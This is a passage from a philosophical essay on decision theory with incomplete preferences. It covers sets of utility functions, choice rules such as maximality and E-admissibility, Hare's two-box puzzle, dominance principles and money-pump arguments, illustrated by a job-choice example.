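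A set of functions also accounts for the ranges that Cubitt and colleagues found when they asked people to value gambles. Under the three functions from the insurance example, √x, log x and −1/x, an even chance of £18 or £14 is as good as a certain £15.94, £15.87 and £15.75 respectively, so someone with all three is undecided only over a range of 19p. For an even chance of £30 or £6, the three sums are £15.71, £13.42 and £10, a range of £5.71. Participants reported average ranges of £1 and £6.55 for gambles with these prizes. We should expect such a difference if people's attitudes to risk are unsettled, because those attitudes matter more when the prizes are further apart.

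### Dropping completeness

Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves thought it "very dubious" whether the idealisation of completeness is appropriate, as quoted in McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*. Aumann (1962) developed the first systematic theory without it in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*. He thought that real people violate all the axioms, but found only completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint".

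Aumann showed that an agent with preference gaps can still have a utility function that gives a higher expected utility to whatever she prefers. But she doesn't always prefer the option with the higher expected utility. For example, u₁ gives law a higher utility than music, yet she does not prefer law. We therefore can't identify her gaps from one function and need a set.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved the central result. Suppose that an agent's preferences over gambles on a finite set of outcomes meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions except for completeness, with continuity restated as below. Then there is a set U of utility functions such that she finds gamble p at least as good as gamble q if and only if

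Σ p(x)·u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)·u(x) for every u in U.

She is indifferent between p and q if every function ranks them equal. She prefers p if every function ranks it at least as high as q and at least one ranks it higher. If some functions rank p higher and others rank q higher, she has a preference gap. This differs slightly from the unanimity rule as we have stated it, since she can prefer p even if one function ranks the two gambles equal. Evren (2014), in *Scalarization methods and expected multi-utility representations*, identifies the preferences for which a well-behaved set of functions can avoid such ties.

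Continuity has to change because the original version rules out most gaps in preference. It requires some gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam to be exactly as good as Bangkok. Suppose that two utility functions both assign 0 to Amsterdam and 1 to Cardiff, but one assigns 0.6 to Bangkok and the other assigns 0.8. The agent prefers Bangkok to a gamble with a 50 per cent chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam, but she prefers the gamble if the chance of Cardiff is 90 per cent. Between 60 and 80 per cent she has no preference, and no gamble is exactly as good as Bangkok. The new version requires only that a preference that holds for a sequence of gambles also holds at the limit. If she finds Bangkok at least as good as a 59 per cent chance of Cardiff, a 59.9 per cent chance, a 59.99 per cent chance and so on, she must also find it at least as good as a 60 per cent chance.

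The gap can span the whole scale. *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 1995) gives an example in which the middle prize may have any utility strictly between 0 and 1. Someone with these utilities would prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, but would have no preference between Bangkok and a chance of Cardiff, whether that chance was 1 per cent or 99 per cent.

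The difference between two gambles can be treated as a shift of probability, such as moving ten percentage points from music to law. A shift is acceptable if the agent finds the new gamble at least as good as the old one. Independence means that a shift's acceptability doesn't depend on its size or on the gamble it starts from, so if moving ten points is acceptable, moving five is too. Transitivity means that one acceptable shift followed by another is also acceptable. If we draw shifts as arrows from a single point, the acceptable ones therefore fill a cone, and continuity ensures that the cone includes its surface.

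Flat boundaries through the point of the cone define it, though a rounded cone needs infinitely many. Each boundary corresponds to a utility function, because the shifts on one side of it are exactly those that do not lower that function's expected value. If the preference were also complete, then for every shift, either the shift or its reverse would be acceptable. The cone would then fill one side of a single boundary, and one utility function would be enough.

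*Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (Leonetti, 2022) covers gambles that each have finitely many possible prizes, drawn from an infinite set. The theorem still holds if all the prizes in the set can be listed in a sequence, but it can fail if there are too many to list, as when a prize can be any length of time.

We can also drop transitivity, which some critics of the small-improvement argument would rather give up than completeness. *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory* (Hara, Ok and Riella, 2015) starts from independence and adds the other conditions one at a time. Leonetti proves a related result for agents who satisfy independence but may violate transitivity, completeness and continuity. Such an agent has a family of sets of utility functions, and finds p at least as good as q if every set contains a function that ranks p at least as high as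 q.

Suppose the family contains only the set {u₁, u₂}. The woman finds law at least as good as music because of u₁, and music at least as good as law because of u₂, so she is indifferent between them. She is also indifferent between music and the improved law job, although she prefers the improved law job to the original. The same two functions can therefore describe either someone with a preference gap or someone whose indifference is not transitive.

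### Why the unanimity rule needs no common scale

To average u₁ and u₂, we had to know how many units on u₁ a unit on u₂ is worth. The unanimity rule doesn't require this because it compares the options only within each function. If we multiply u₂ by 1,000, law is worth 4,000 and music 9,000, so music is still higher. We can therefore rescale each function separately without changing her preferences.

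Leonetti's version of the theorem also shows how far her preferences determine the set. We can rescale the functions, or add any weighted average of them or any limit of such averages, and the set will still represent the same preferences. For instance, if law and music were the only options, adding the mean of u₁ and u₂ would change nothing, because an option with higher utility under both functions also has higher utility under their mean.

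The unanimity rule therefore keeps the preferences that would hold under averaging whatever probabilities and common scale we chose. This makes it useful when we have no idea about either. But it ignores how much is at stake. Suppose music were 5,000 units better on u₂ instead of 5, while law stayed 4 units better on u₁. Even someone sure that the two functions shared a scale would have no preference under the unanimity rule.

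### Choosing when the functions disagree

The woman still has to take a job. Suppose the orchestra makes her a second offer, to work as its manager:

| | Law | Music | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 10 | 6 | 7 |
| u₂ | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Worst case | 4 | 6 | 7 |

Aumann suggested that she may choose any option unless she prefers another available option to it. This rule, called maximality, allows all three jobs, because u₁ ranks law above the manager's job and music below it, while u₂ reverses that order.

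Under E-admissibility, which Levi proposed in 1974, she may choose an option only if it is best on at least one function in the set. Law is best on u₁ and music on u₂, but the manager's job is best on neither, so she may not take it. If only law and music are available, both rules allow either job, even if the law firm adds $100. Both rules therefore reproduce her insensitivity to the extra $100, but they forbid her to take the original law job when the improved one is available.

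The case for maximality is that she has no preference that would justify rejecting the manager's job, since she can't name a job she likes better. A defender of E-admissibility can answer that she doesn't need to name one, because she knows that one available job is better according to u₁ and a different one is better according to u₂.

This answer depends on which functions are in the set. If the manager's job were worth 8 on both u₁ and u₂, it would still be best on neither. But its mean would be 8, compared with 7 for law and 7.5 for music, so E-admissibility would allow it if the set also contained the mean of u₁ and u₂. Adding the mean changes no preference between two options, so we can't learn from those preferences whether the mean belongs in the set. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues show in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that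 choices among three options can distinguish sets of probabilities that pairwise comparisons cannot, and the same is true here of sets of utility functions.

At the original value of 7, the manager's job is not best on any weighted average of u₁ and u₂, so E-admissibility rules it out either way. Maximality also rules it out if she is willing to roll a die. A gamble with a one-in-three chance of law and otherwise music has an expected utility of

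(1/3)·10 + (2/3)·6 = 7.33 on u₁ and (1/3)·4 + (2/3)·9 = 7.33 on u₂.

She prefers this gamble to the manager's job on both functions. Schervish and colleagues explain that, for sets of probabilities, maximality and E-admissibility always agree if the agent may randomise among her options and the set includes its boundary and every average of its members. The same reasoning applies to utilities. So the disagreement between the rules matters mainly to people who can't or won't randomise, or who deny that the averages belong in the set.

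### Playing safe

She could instead choose the option with the highest minimum expected utility across the functions in the set. This worst-case rule selects the manager's job, the only one that E-admissibility rules out. Schervish and colleagues find the same pattern for an agent who is unsure of a probability. One bet pays 1 in the first state and nothing in the second, another does the reverse, and a third option pays 0.4 for certain. If the first state's probability may be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75, maximality allows all three, E-admissibility allows only the two bets, and the worst-case rule selects the certain 0.4.

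In that example, the agent has one known utility function, so it makes sense to ask which probability is worst for a bet. When the utility functions differ, the worst-case rule requires a common scale. If we multiply u₂ by 3, the three jobs are worth 12, 27 and 21 under u₂, their worst cases are 10, 6 and 7, and she should choose law. Adding 10 to the original u₂ instead gives the same worst cases. So the worst-case rule requires comparable zero points as well as the comparable units that averaging requires.

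Like averaging, the rule gives each option a single number, so it can't represent practical insensitivity. It gives her a definite preference for music over law, by 6 to 4, and an extra $100 raises law's worst case only to 4.01.

Independence fails as well. She prefers music to law under the worst-case rule, so independence requires her to prefer music to any gamble between them. But the gamble with the die has a worst case of 7.33, higher than music's 6. She would therefore rather roll the die than take either job for certain, even though she will end up with a job whose worst case is 4 or 6.

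Levi gave security a smaller role. As Schervish and colleagues note, E-admissibility is only the first step of his theory, and the agent may then use considerations such as security to choose among the remaining options. If the woman judges security by the worst case, she first rejects the manager's job and then picks music over law. Unlike the first step, the second needs a common scale.

A more permissive rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Frederic Schick and Joshua Gert, rejects an option only if its highest value is below another option's lowest value. This rule also compares numbers from different functions, and it is too permissive for this case. The original law job's values range from 4 to 10, and those of the law job with the extra $100 range from 4.01 to 10.01. These ranges overlap, so the rule would let her turn down the $100.

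### What does the set stand for?

The same set can describe people in different conditions. In *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, Weirich mentions a college graduate deciding whether to go to medical school who cannot judge precisely how attractive a physician's life would be. Weirich thinks that reflection cannot make up for a lack of experience, so even an ideally rational agent may have imprecise utilities. The fruit buyer is in a similar position before she tries a banana. If she has a settled preference but doesn't know it, one function in her set is the right one.

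If the set represents ignorance, she should be wary of E-admissibility. Suppose the manager's job is worth 8 on both functions, and exactly one of u₁ and u₂ is hers. The manager's job is then certain not to be her best option, but it may well be the sensible choice, just as Jill should prescribe the drug that is certain not to be the best for her patient. E-admissibility would forbid the job because it allows only options that are best on u₁ or on u₂. She can avoid this by adding the weighted averages of u₁ and u₂ to the set, although none of them is a candidate for her actual utility function.

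In other cases, the functions represent conflicting values. Leonetti's example is someone buying a car who cares about price, fuel efficiency, safety and style. The woman with the job offers might have u₁ when she thinks about security and u₂ when she thinks about what she loves doing. More experience need not eliminate either, since both express things she wants. Levi thought such conflicts were a reason to suspend judgement between the rival ways of valuing the options. In his view, the averages belong in the set because they are possible compromises, which someone shouldn't rule out before resolving the conflict.

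A third possibility is that nothing about her determines a utility function. Thoma argues that people often have vague desires, or no settled view of how to weigh one desire against another, and that there may be several permissible ways for them to make their preferences precise. Each function in the set would represent one of these ways. Thoma uses this to criticise economists who try to work out what someone's preferences would be if they were consistent, and use those to measure her welfare. Even if she ought to have precise preferences, it doesn't follow that there are particular ones she ought to have. Until she settles on some, an adviser who measured her welfare by u₁ or by u₂ would be making the choice for her.

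Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, thinks that standard theory is essentially right for agents who have reached a judgement about everything that bears on their decision, but that people rarely reach this point. Bradley bases a theory of imprecise attitudes on preferences that the agent could coherently extend to the options she has not yet compared. Jeffrey similarly requires that she be able to fill the gaps in her preferences without violating the other conditions. The set then contains a utility function for each way of filling those gaps.

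Philosophers who disagree about hard cases can also use the same set. Chang, who thinks that law and music may be on a par, considers the permissible differences in value between them, which here would be 4 on u₁ and −5 on u₂. On this view, the jobs are on a par because one difference is positive and the other negative. They would be incomparable only if there were no permissible differences. The set can therefore represent a preference as unsettled without explaining why it is unsettled.

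### When beliefs are unsettled too

So far, the woman has known the probabilities. A set of pairs, each with a probability function and a utility function, can represent someone unsure of both her beliefs and her utilities. Under the unanimity rule, she prefers one act to another only if the first has a higher expected utility on every pair.

Averages are no longer harmless. Suppose the law firm promises her an early partnership if a merger goes through. On a scale from 0 for nothing to 1 for the best prize she can imagine, she has two pairs:

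| | Probability of the merger | Value of the partnership | Value of the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Second pair | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Average of each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

A ticket with a one-in-ten chance of the best prize is worth 0.1 on both pairs, so she prefers it to the promise. But if we average the probabilities and utilities separately, the promise is worth 0.25, which reverses the preference. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove the much stronger result that if two people differ in both their beliefs and their values but agree on how to rank at least two prizes, the only precise preferences that respect everything they agree on are those of one person or the other, so the set of pairs that represents their shared preferences has only two members.

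Other models combine every probability function with every utility function. Tsogbadral Galaabaatar and Edi Karni published axioms for such a model in 2013. As *Certainty Equivalent and Utility Indifference Pricing for Incomplete Preferences* (2019) explains, their model has two simpler special cases, one with several probability functions and a single utility function, and one with a single probability function and several utility functions. The second fits the woman with the two job offers.

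Combining every probability with every utility can create new gaps in an agent's preferences. In the merger example, she must also consider a 0.9 chance of something worth 0.9, which is 0.81, and a 0.1 chance of something worth 0.1, which is 0.01. The ticket is no longer better on every combination, so she loses her preference for it. That is reasonable if her doubts about the merger are unrelated to her doubts about partnership. If they are connected, perhaps because she expects the merger only in moods when she thinks little of partnership, the model discards the connection.

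E-admissibility extends to either kind of set. In Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane's *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, an option is admissible exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probability-utility pair in the set.

### Sharp edges

A set of utility functions replaces one exact boundary with two, and it is hard to believe that anyone's desires are so exact. In Thoma's example of the countryside flat and the flats near work, the buyer stops preferring the countryside flat when the flat near work reaches one exact size, and starts preferring the flat near work at a larger exact size. Similarly, a raise of $50,001 would settle the choice between law and music, but one of $49,999 would not.

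Weirich's distinction between an attitude and the numbers that represent it suggests a reply. The agent's attitude to the law job has definite features, but which number describes it is indeterminate. We could say that which set describes it is also indeterminate, and treat the set's exact edges as a side effect of using mathematics. This is a fair defence of the set as a model, but it means we shouldn't take the model's results seriously when the raise is close to $50,000.

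We could also allow functions that are neither clearly in the set nor clearly outside it. For some raises, it would then be unclear whether she preferred law. This would be more realistic, but the theorem of Dubra and colleagues would not apply directly, because it assumes continuity, which gives the set of acceptable shifts an exact boundary.

Crossing an edge also changes her preference less than crossing the single boundary did. If she has one number for each job, an extra $100 can switch her preference from music to law, but with a set like hers, crossing an edge only moves her between having no preference and having one. An extra $100 can make this difference near two particular salaries, but it makes none across the $90,000 between them.

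### Lost confidence

A set without probabilities does not distinguish a far-fetched candidate from any other. Suppose the fruit buyer is 99 per cent confident of u_A. If u_B is also in her set, she has no preference between an apple and a banana, and she may buy either under both maximality and E-admissibility. This seems clearly wrong if she is only uncertain what her tastes are and has good evidence about them.

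Those who use sets to represent preference gaps can reply that they never meant to describe the woman. If neither u₁ nor u₂ is her utility function, she has no probabilities that the set could omit. But someone with a preference gap may still feel much more comfortable with one way of valuing things than another. Bradley argues that decisions should depend on how confident the agent is in both her beliefs and her desires, and that imprecise theories need to include this confidence to answer the objections to them.

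One way to account for the agent's confidence is to exclude utility functions in which she has too little. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar proposal for probabilities by Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin. The agent rates how reliable each probability function is, keeps those above some cutoff, and applies the worst-case rule to them. The fruit buyer could keep only utility functions in which she has at least 5 per cent confidence, and would then prefer the apple. But the cutoff is another sharp boundary, and she would ignore a function in which she had 4 per cent confidence even if the banana were overwhelmingly better according to it.

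The set can also reflect what the agent knows about her utility function. Suppose the woman with the job offers doesn't know whether hers is u₁ or u₂, thinks the two equally likely, and is sure only that a unit on u₂ counts for between half and twice as much as a unit on u₁. We can then replace u₁ and u₂ in the set with the averages that this range allows, u₁ + k·u₂ for every k from 0.5 to 2. (Leaving out the factor of a half only rescales them.) She still has no preference, because law is better at k = 0.5 and music is better at k = 2.

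However, a smaller raise would now be enough to decide between the jobs. If law improves by d units on both u₁ and u₂, then at k = 2 law is worth 18 + 3d and music is worth 24, so law is better on every mean once d is above 2. She should therefore take the law job for any raise above $20,000, compared with $50,000 when the set contained u₁ and u₂ themselves. If she were sure that k was 1, she would prefer music at first, and any raise above $5,000 would make her prefer law.

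## What should the agent do when its utility functions disagree about risky or repeated choices?

So far, the woman with the two job offers has known which job she was choosing. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, considers someone with a preference gap who doesn't know which item they are choosing. In his example, you have no preference between two items, A and B, and adding a dollar to either one would not change that. Someone tosses a coin to decide which item goes in which of two opaque boxes, then puts a dollar in the right-hand box. You may take one box.

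To put the woman in this position, suppose one box contains a contract for the law job and the other a contract for the music job. Whichever job is in the right-hand box pays an extra $100 a year.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right box | Law + $100 | Music + $100 |
| Left box | Music | Law |

On the earlier figures, u₁ assigns 10 to law and 6 to music, u₂ assigns 4 to law and 9 to music, and both add 0.01 for $100 a year. The right box therefore has an expected utility of 8.01 on u₁ and 6.51 on u₂, compared with 8 and 6.5 for the left box. Every function in her set ranks the right box higher, so she prefers it under the unanimity rule. The functions agree because each box gives her an even chance of either job, and the right box adds $100 a year.

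But she has no preference between the contents of the two boxes, however the coin landed. If it landed heads, she is choosing between the improved law job and music, and if tails, between the improved music job and law. The extra $100 is not enough to make her prefer the improved job in either case. It is therefore unclear whether she may take the left box.

### Prospects or states?

Hare leans towards prospectism, on which an act is permissible if and only if it has the highest expected utility on at least one way of filling the gaps in the agent's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as the same rule as E-admissibility. The right box has the higher expected utility on every way of filling the woman's gaps, because she prefers each job with the extra $100 to the same job without it. So she must take the right box under both prospectism and maximality.

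In support of this, Hare compares the puzzle with a simpler one in which there is only one box. A coin toss has determined which contract is inside, and she can take the box with or without an extra $100 a year. She should obviously take the $100. An act's prospect is the list of outcomes it might lead to, with a probability for each. Taking the box with the $100 has the same prospect as taking the right box in the original puzzle, and taking it without the $100 has the same prospect as taking the left box. If prospects alone determine what she may do, she must take the right box.

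Bales, Cohen and Handfield reject this conclusion in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*. They call an act competitive if, in every state of the world, its outcome is no worse than that of any alternative. Their principle, Competitiveness, is that competitive acts are permissible, provided that the agent's choice does not affect how probable the states are. With one box, declining the $100 is not competitive, because it leaves her with a worse contract in both states. With two boxes, taking either one is competitive and therefore permissible.

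Bales and colleagues also observe that she should take the $100 with the single box whatever the odds. With two boxes, prospectism requires her to take the right one only if the odds are almost exactly even. If p is the probability that the law contract is on the right, the right box leads by

4·(2p − 1) + 0.01 on u₁ and 5·(1 − 2p) + 0.01 on u₂.

Both numbers are positive only if p is between 49.875 and 50.1 per cent. Bales and colleagues think this shows a mismatch between prospectism and the intuition behind it. A prospectist can reply that we should expect this result. If p is 45 per cent, the left box gives her a better chance of law and the right box a better chance of music. She has no settled view of how to weigh one against the other, so $100 shouldn't decide between the boxes. With the single box, she should still take the $100 because it makes her better off in every state, whereas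 taking the right box doesn't.

### If she could look inside

The woman knows that if she opened both boxes, she would have no preference between the contracts. Hare considers a second theory, deferentialism, on which she may defer to her better-informed self and take either box. Deferentialism lets us use a different utility function in each state. If we use u₂ for heads and u₁ for tails, the left box contains the better job either way, so she may take it. This requires adding numbers from different functions, so Hare first puts the functions on a common scale by choosing two outcomes and assigning them the values 0 and 1 on every function.

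Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, deny that people may always defer in this way. Suppose a coin flip determines which of two otherwise identical law contracts pays an extra $100. The woman knows that she would not be indifferent if she could read them, yet she should be indifferent now. So she should not adopt some of her informed self's attitudes. Anyone who thinks she may adopt her informed self's lack of preference needs to explain why that attitude is different.

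Schoenfield's *Decision Making in the Face of Parity* (2014) offers such an explanation. It defends a principle close to Competitiveness, on the grounds that a decision theory should serve our interest in getting good outcomes. Lederman's *Of marbles and matchsticks* (2023) quotes Schoenfield's complaint that rival theories impose requirements that "transcend what we actually care about: the achievement of value". The woman cares about which job she gets, and she can be certain that she won't prefer the job in the right box to the job in the left.

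Francis and Gustafsson reply that she cares about jobs because of particular things they offer, such as pay and fulfilment. Music is more fulfilling, so the left box is more fulfilling after heads and the right box is more fulfilling after tails, by the same amount, and these advantages cancel out. The difference in basic pay between law and music cancels out too, which leaves the right box ahead by $100. So everything she values about the jobs is either evenly balanced or favours the right box.

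Bales and colleagues had already criticised this way of separating an outcome into parts. In their example, someone whose house has burned down chooses between two boxes. One contains a voucher for a suit shop and the other a voucher for a casual clothes shop, with a coin toss determining which voucher goes in which box. The right box also contains a dollar. If the coin landed heads, the casual voucher is in the left box and each box also contains a suit. This person strongly prefers the casual voucher with a suit to anything that includes the suit-shop voucher, so he should take the left box. But if we count each item separately, both boxes offer the same chances of each voucher and of a suit, and only the dollar distinguishes them.

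Separate counting fails because a suit is worth more to someone who can also get casual clothes. The woman's $100 is worth the same to her with either job, so the example doesn't undermine the case for the right box. But it does show that Francis and Gustafsson's argument applies only when the things an agent cares about don't affect one another's value.

### Which principles conflict?

Doody shows that four attractive principles are inconsistent if preference gaps are permissible and a small improvement need not close them:

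- Neutrality: be indifferent between two options if every outcome is equally likely under both.
- Strict Dominance: prefer one option to another if you prefer its outcome in every state.
- Sensitivity to Sweetening: when you are indifferent between two options, anything you prefer to one of them you should also prefer to the other.
- Never Worse: you need not prefer one option to another if there is no state in which you prefer its outcome.

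Neutrality implies that the woman should be indifferent between the left box and the right box without the extra $100. Strict Dominance implies that she should prefer the right box with the $100 to the right box without it. Together with Sensitivity to Sweetening, these imply that she should prefer the right box with the $100 to the left box, which contradicts Never Worse.

Francis and Gustafsson defend Stochastic Dominance, a principle that also favours the right box and doesn't require utilities. Under this principle, you should prefer one gamble to another if, for every possible outcome, it is at least as likely to give you something at least as preferred as that outcome, and for some outcome it is more likely to. For instance, the right box gives the woman a 50 per cent chance of something at least as good as law with the extra $100, while the left box gives her no chance of that.

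Anyone who accepts Competitiveness has to reject Stochastic Dominance, and Francis and Gustafsson argue that this is costly. Their argument uses a third outcome that is worse than both jobs in every way, which we can suppose is having no job. If a coin will determine whether the woman gets the law job or nothing, she shouldn't mind which side of the coin wins her the job. The same is true of music or nothing. Neither case involves a preference gap. Now consider four gambles, each with three equally likely states:

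| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | Law | Music | No job |
| G₂ | No job | Music | Law |
| G₃ | Music | No job | Law |
| G₄ | Music | Law | No job |

From each gamble to the next, one job trades places with no job, and the outcome in the remaining state stays the same. The sure-thing principle lets her ignore any state in which two gambles have the same outcome. She should therefore be indifferent between G₁ and G₂, G₂ and G₃, and G₃ and G₄. By transitivity, she should be indifferent between G₁ and G₄, which is G₁ with law and music swapped.

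If we now ignore the third state, it follows that she shouldn't mind which side of a coin wins her the law job and which wins her the music job. Adding $100 to both jobs in one of two such gambles should then make her prefer that gamble. To avoid this conclusion, a defender of Competitiveness has to give up transitivity or the sure-thing principle, or claim that it matters which side of the coin wins her the law job even when the alternative is nothing.

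Prospectism has surprising results too. In Doody's version of the puzzle, the prizes are a ski trip and a beach holiday, and one box also contains $20. Suppose you can either pay $2.50 for that box or roll a die. If you roll the die, you get the box with the $20 for free, unless you roll a 1, in which case you get the other box.

| | Heads, roll 1 | Heads, roll 2–6 | Tails, roll 1 | Tails, roll 2–6 |
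|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $2.50 | Ski + $17.50 | Ski + $17.50 | Beach + $17.50 | Beach + $17.50 |
| Roll the die | Beach | Ski + $20 | Ski | Beach + $20 |

Rolling the die has a five-in-six chance of leaving you $2.50 better off than paying would, and otherwise you have no preference between the results. But prospectism requires you to pay if you value money linearly and independently of the trips. Both options give you an even chance of either trip, and paying leaves you with $17.50, while rolling leaves you with $16.67 on average. Doody used this case against prospectism in *Parity, prospects, and predominance* (2019).

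In the later chapter, however, Doody derives the same verdict without assuming prospectism or Neutrality. The main premise applies only to pairs of options with no preference gap between their outcomes in any state. On this premise, you should be indifferent between two such options if the probability-weighted advantages of each over the other are equal. Together with transitivity and dominance, this implies that you should pay the $2.50.

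I think the verdict is less strange than it looks. When you roll a 1, you miss out on $17.50, and the only reason you don't notice the loss is that you also get a different trip. The change of trip is no advantage overall, because you get the beach instead of skiing after heads and skiing instead of the beach after tails.

### Preferring a gamble to what one has

The unanimity rule also conflicts with Lederman's principle of Negative Dominance, which is weaker than Competitiveness. According to this principle, if someone prefers one gamble to another, and doesn't care about gambling for its own sake, she must prefer some prize of the first to some prize of the second. The woman's preferences violate it. She prefers a gamble with a one-in-three chance of law and a two-in-three chance of music to the manager's job at the orchestra, but she prefers neither law nor music to that job.

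Negative Dominance allows the agent in Hare's puzzle to prefer the right box, because the law job with the extra $100 is better than the original law job, even though they occur in different states. It is also consistent with Stochastic Dominance. So someone who rejects Competitiveness might well accept Negative Dominance.

Lederman's main example is Mira, who has five marbles and five matchsticks. She would like more of either, but she has no preference about whether to trade two marbles for four matchsticks, or two matchsticks for four marbles. Suppose a coin toss determines which trade she makes. On average she gains one marble and one matchstick, and she would gladly accept that gain if it were certain. Yet it seems odd that she should have to accept the toss if she wouldn't choose either trade over what she has.

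Mira values each additional marble equally, and each additional matchstick equally, and she is neither attracted to risk nor averse to it. Lederman therefore assumes that if a gamble affects only her marbles or only her matchsticks, she is indifferent between it and its average. He calls this Unidimensional Expectations. Together with the independence condition, it implies that she should accept the coin toss. Writing her gains as (matchsticks, marbles), the argument goes as follows:

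1. An even chance of gaining or losing four matchsticks is as good as what she has. The same is true for marbles.
2. By independence, a four-sided die that gives (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) or (0, −4) is also as good as what she has.
3. If we change (−4, 0) to (−4, 4) and (0, −4) to (4, −4), the die becomes better than what she has.
4. Two of the four results are now (−4, 4) and (0, 4), which are together as good as (−2, 4) for certain. The other two are (4, 0) and (4, −4), which are together as good as (4, −2).
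5. The improved die is therefore as good as an even chance of (−2, 4) or (4, −2), which is the coin toss that would decide her trade.

So if Mira's preferences are rational, we have to reject at least one of Unidimensional Expectations, independence and Negative Dominance. The technical companion paper *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* extends this conflict to other conditions on choice under uncertainty.

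Francis and Gustafsson reject Negative Dominance. Suppose someone can take a job with a $160,000 salary and 35 days' holiday, or toss a coin between two other jobs, one with $100,000 and 55 days and the other with $200,000 and 5 days. She might have no preference between the first job and either of the others. But the coin toss gives her only $150,000 and 30 days on average, so if she values money and holidays linearly, it seems reasonable for her to prefer the first job to the toss.

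Repetition makes this reply more persuasive. If Mira had enough marbles and matchsticks to cover any temporary losses and made her coin toss 100 times, she would end up with more of both if heads came up from 34 to 66 times, which has a probability of about 99.9 per cent. But she may toss the coin only once, and then she will certainly have to give up some of one to get more of the other.

Lederman shows that Mira can keep Negative Dominance if she gives up independence. She can still follow Stochastic Dominance, and she can value a gamble at its average whenever she can compare all its prizes with one another. But he wants an explanation of why independence should fail for someone who is not averse to risk, and he does not settle on either view.

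Competitiveness fits Mira less well. Suppose she must choose between two coin tosses. In the first, she loses four matchsticks on heads and gains four on tails. In the second, she loses two marbles on heads and gains four on tails. Unidimensional Expectations implies that she should prefer the second, because it gains her one marble on average and the first gains her nothing on average. But Competitiveness lets her choose the first, because she need not prefer the second toss's result on either heads or tails. Hare's deferentialism would even let her keep what she has rather than take an even chance of gaining 100 matchsticks or losing one.

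### Choosing on behalf of other people

Negative Dominance can also conflict with doing what is best for each person. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, consider which of two lotteries is better, rather than which one somebody prefers. Suppose an aunt can influence the careers of two nieces. For each niece, neither an artist's life nor a banker's life is better than the other, even if the artist's salary is raised by $1,000.

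| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | First niece artist, second banker | First niece banker, second artist |
| Lottery 2 | Both artists, with $1,000 more each | Both bankers |

Lottery 2 is better for each niece, because it replaces an even chance of being an artist with an even chance of being a better-paid artist. It is therefore better overall, according to a principle the paper calls Personal Good. The principle compares lotteries that give every possible person the same chance of existing. One such lottery is better than another if, for any given life, it gives each person at least as high a chance of a life at least that good, and it gives someone a higher chance.

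But neither outcome of Lottery 2 seems better than either outcome of Lottery 1. For instance, two artists are no better than an artist and a banker if the two careers can't be ranked. Negative Dominance therefore implies that Lottery 2 is not better. Tarsney and colleagues prove that, given modest background assumptions, these two principles together rule out incomparable lives.

They present this as an argument that any two outcomes can be ranked, but they also discuss which principle someone who disagrees should give up. They find it most natural to reject Negative Dominance, especially for people who think incomparability is really indeterminacy between complete rankings. An egalitarian might reject Personal Good instead, because it ignores how equal the nieces' lives will turn out to be.

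### Two swaps and a loss

Preference gaps can also leave an agent worse off when there is no uncertainty. Suppose the woman has the law job with the extra $100. She accepts an offer to trade it for the music job, then accepts another to trade the music job for the original law job. Maximality and E-admissibility both allow each trade considered separately, but she ends up $100 a year worse off.

| Plan | Final job | u₁ | u₂ |
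|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to swap | Law + $100 | 10.01 | 4.01 |
| Swap once | Music | 6 | 9 |
| Swap twice | Law | 10 | 4 |

She would also pay a small sum to get the extra $100 back, and the swaps could then begin again. Bales and colleagues describe such a cycle, in which the agent pays ten cents each time round.

Peterson's *Prospectism and the weak money pump argument* (2015) objects that prospectism permits people to make a series of choices that they know will lead to a sure loss, and argues that we should reject any theory that does so. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) uses a similar series of choices to argue that preferences with gaps are irrational. A central assumption is that what someone may rationally choose depends only on the options still ahead of her. If she now has the music job, it doesn't matter how she got it. Since she has no preference between music and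 law, she may take the law job, even if she has just given up a better-paid version of it.

Francis and Gustafsson acknowledge that money pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best ones against cyclic preferences. Someone with cyclic preferences prefers each new option to the one she has, so following her preferences leads to the loss. The woman could have refused either swap without going against any preference. According to Pettigrew's *Choosing from a point of view* (2025), Teddy Seidenfeld replies that a sure loss is a sign of irrationality only if the agent's theory requires the loss, not if it merely permits it.

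Some ways of handling gaps do lead to losses that the agent's preferences require. Bales and colleagues also find it plausible that if some acts are competitive and others are not, the agent must choose a competitive one. They call this Strong Competitiveness. Francis and Gustafsson show that a closely related principle produces cycles. Consider three tickets, with three equally likely states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
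|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket X | Law + $100 | Music | Law |
| Ticket Y | Law | Law + $100 | Music |
| Ticket Z | Music | Law | Law + $100 |

Ticket X is better than Y in the first state, Y is better than Z in the second, and Z is better than X in the third. In the other states, she has no preference between the two tickets in each pair. If she has to choose between two tickets at a time, she must choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. If she also prefers whichever ticket she must choose, she will pay a small amount for each exchange and end up with her original ticket. Prospectism avoids this cycle because all three tickets have the same prospect.

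### Making plans and remembering offers

The woman can avoid the loss from the two swaps by choosing between whole plans. Both u₁ and u₂ rank swapping twice below refusing to swap, so maximality applied to plans rules out swapping twice. She may still swap once, as long as she then keeps the music job.

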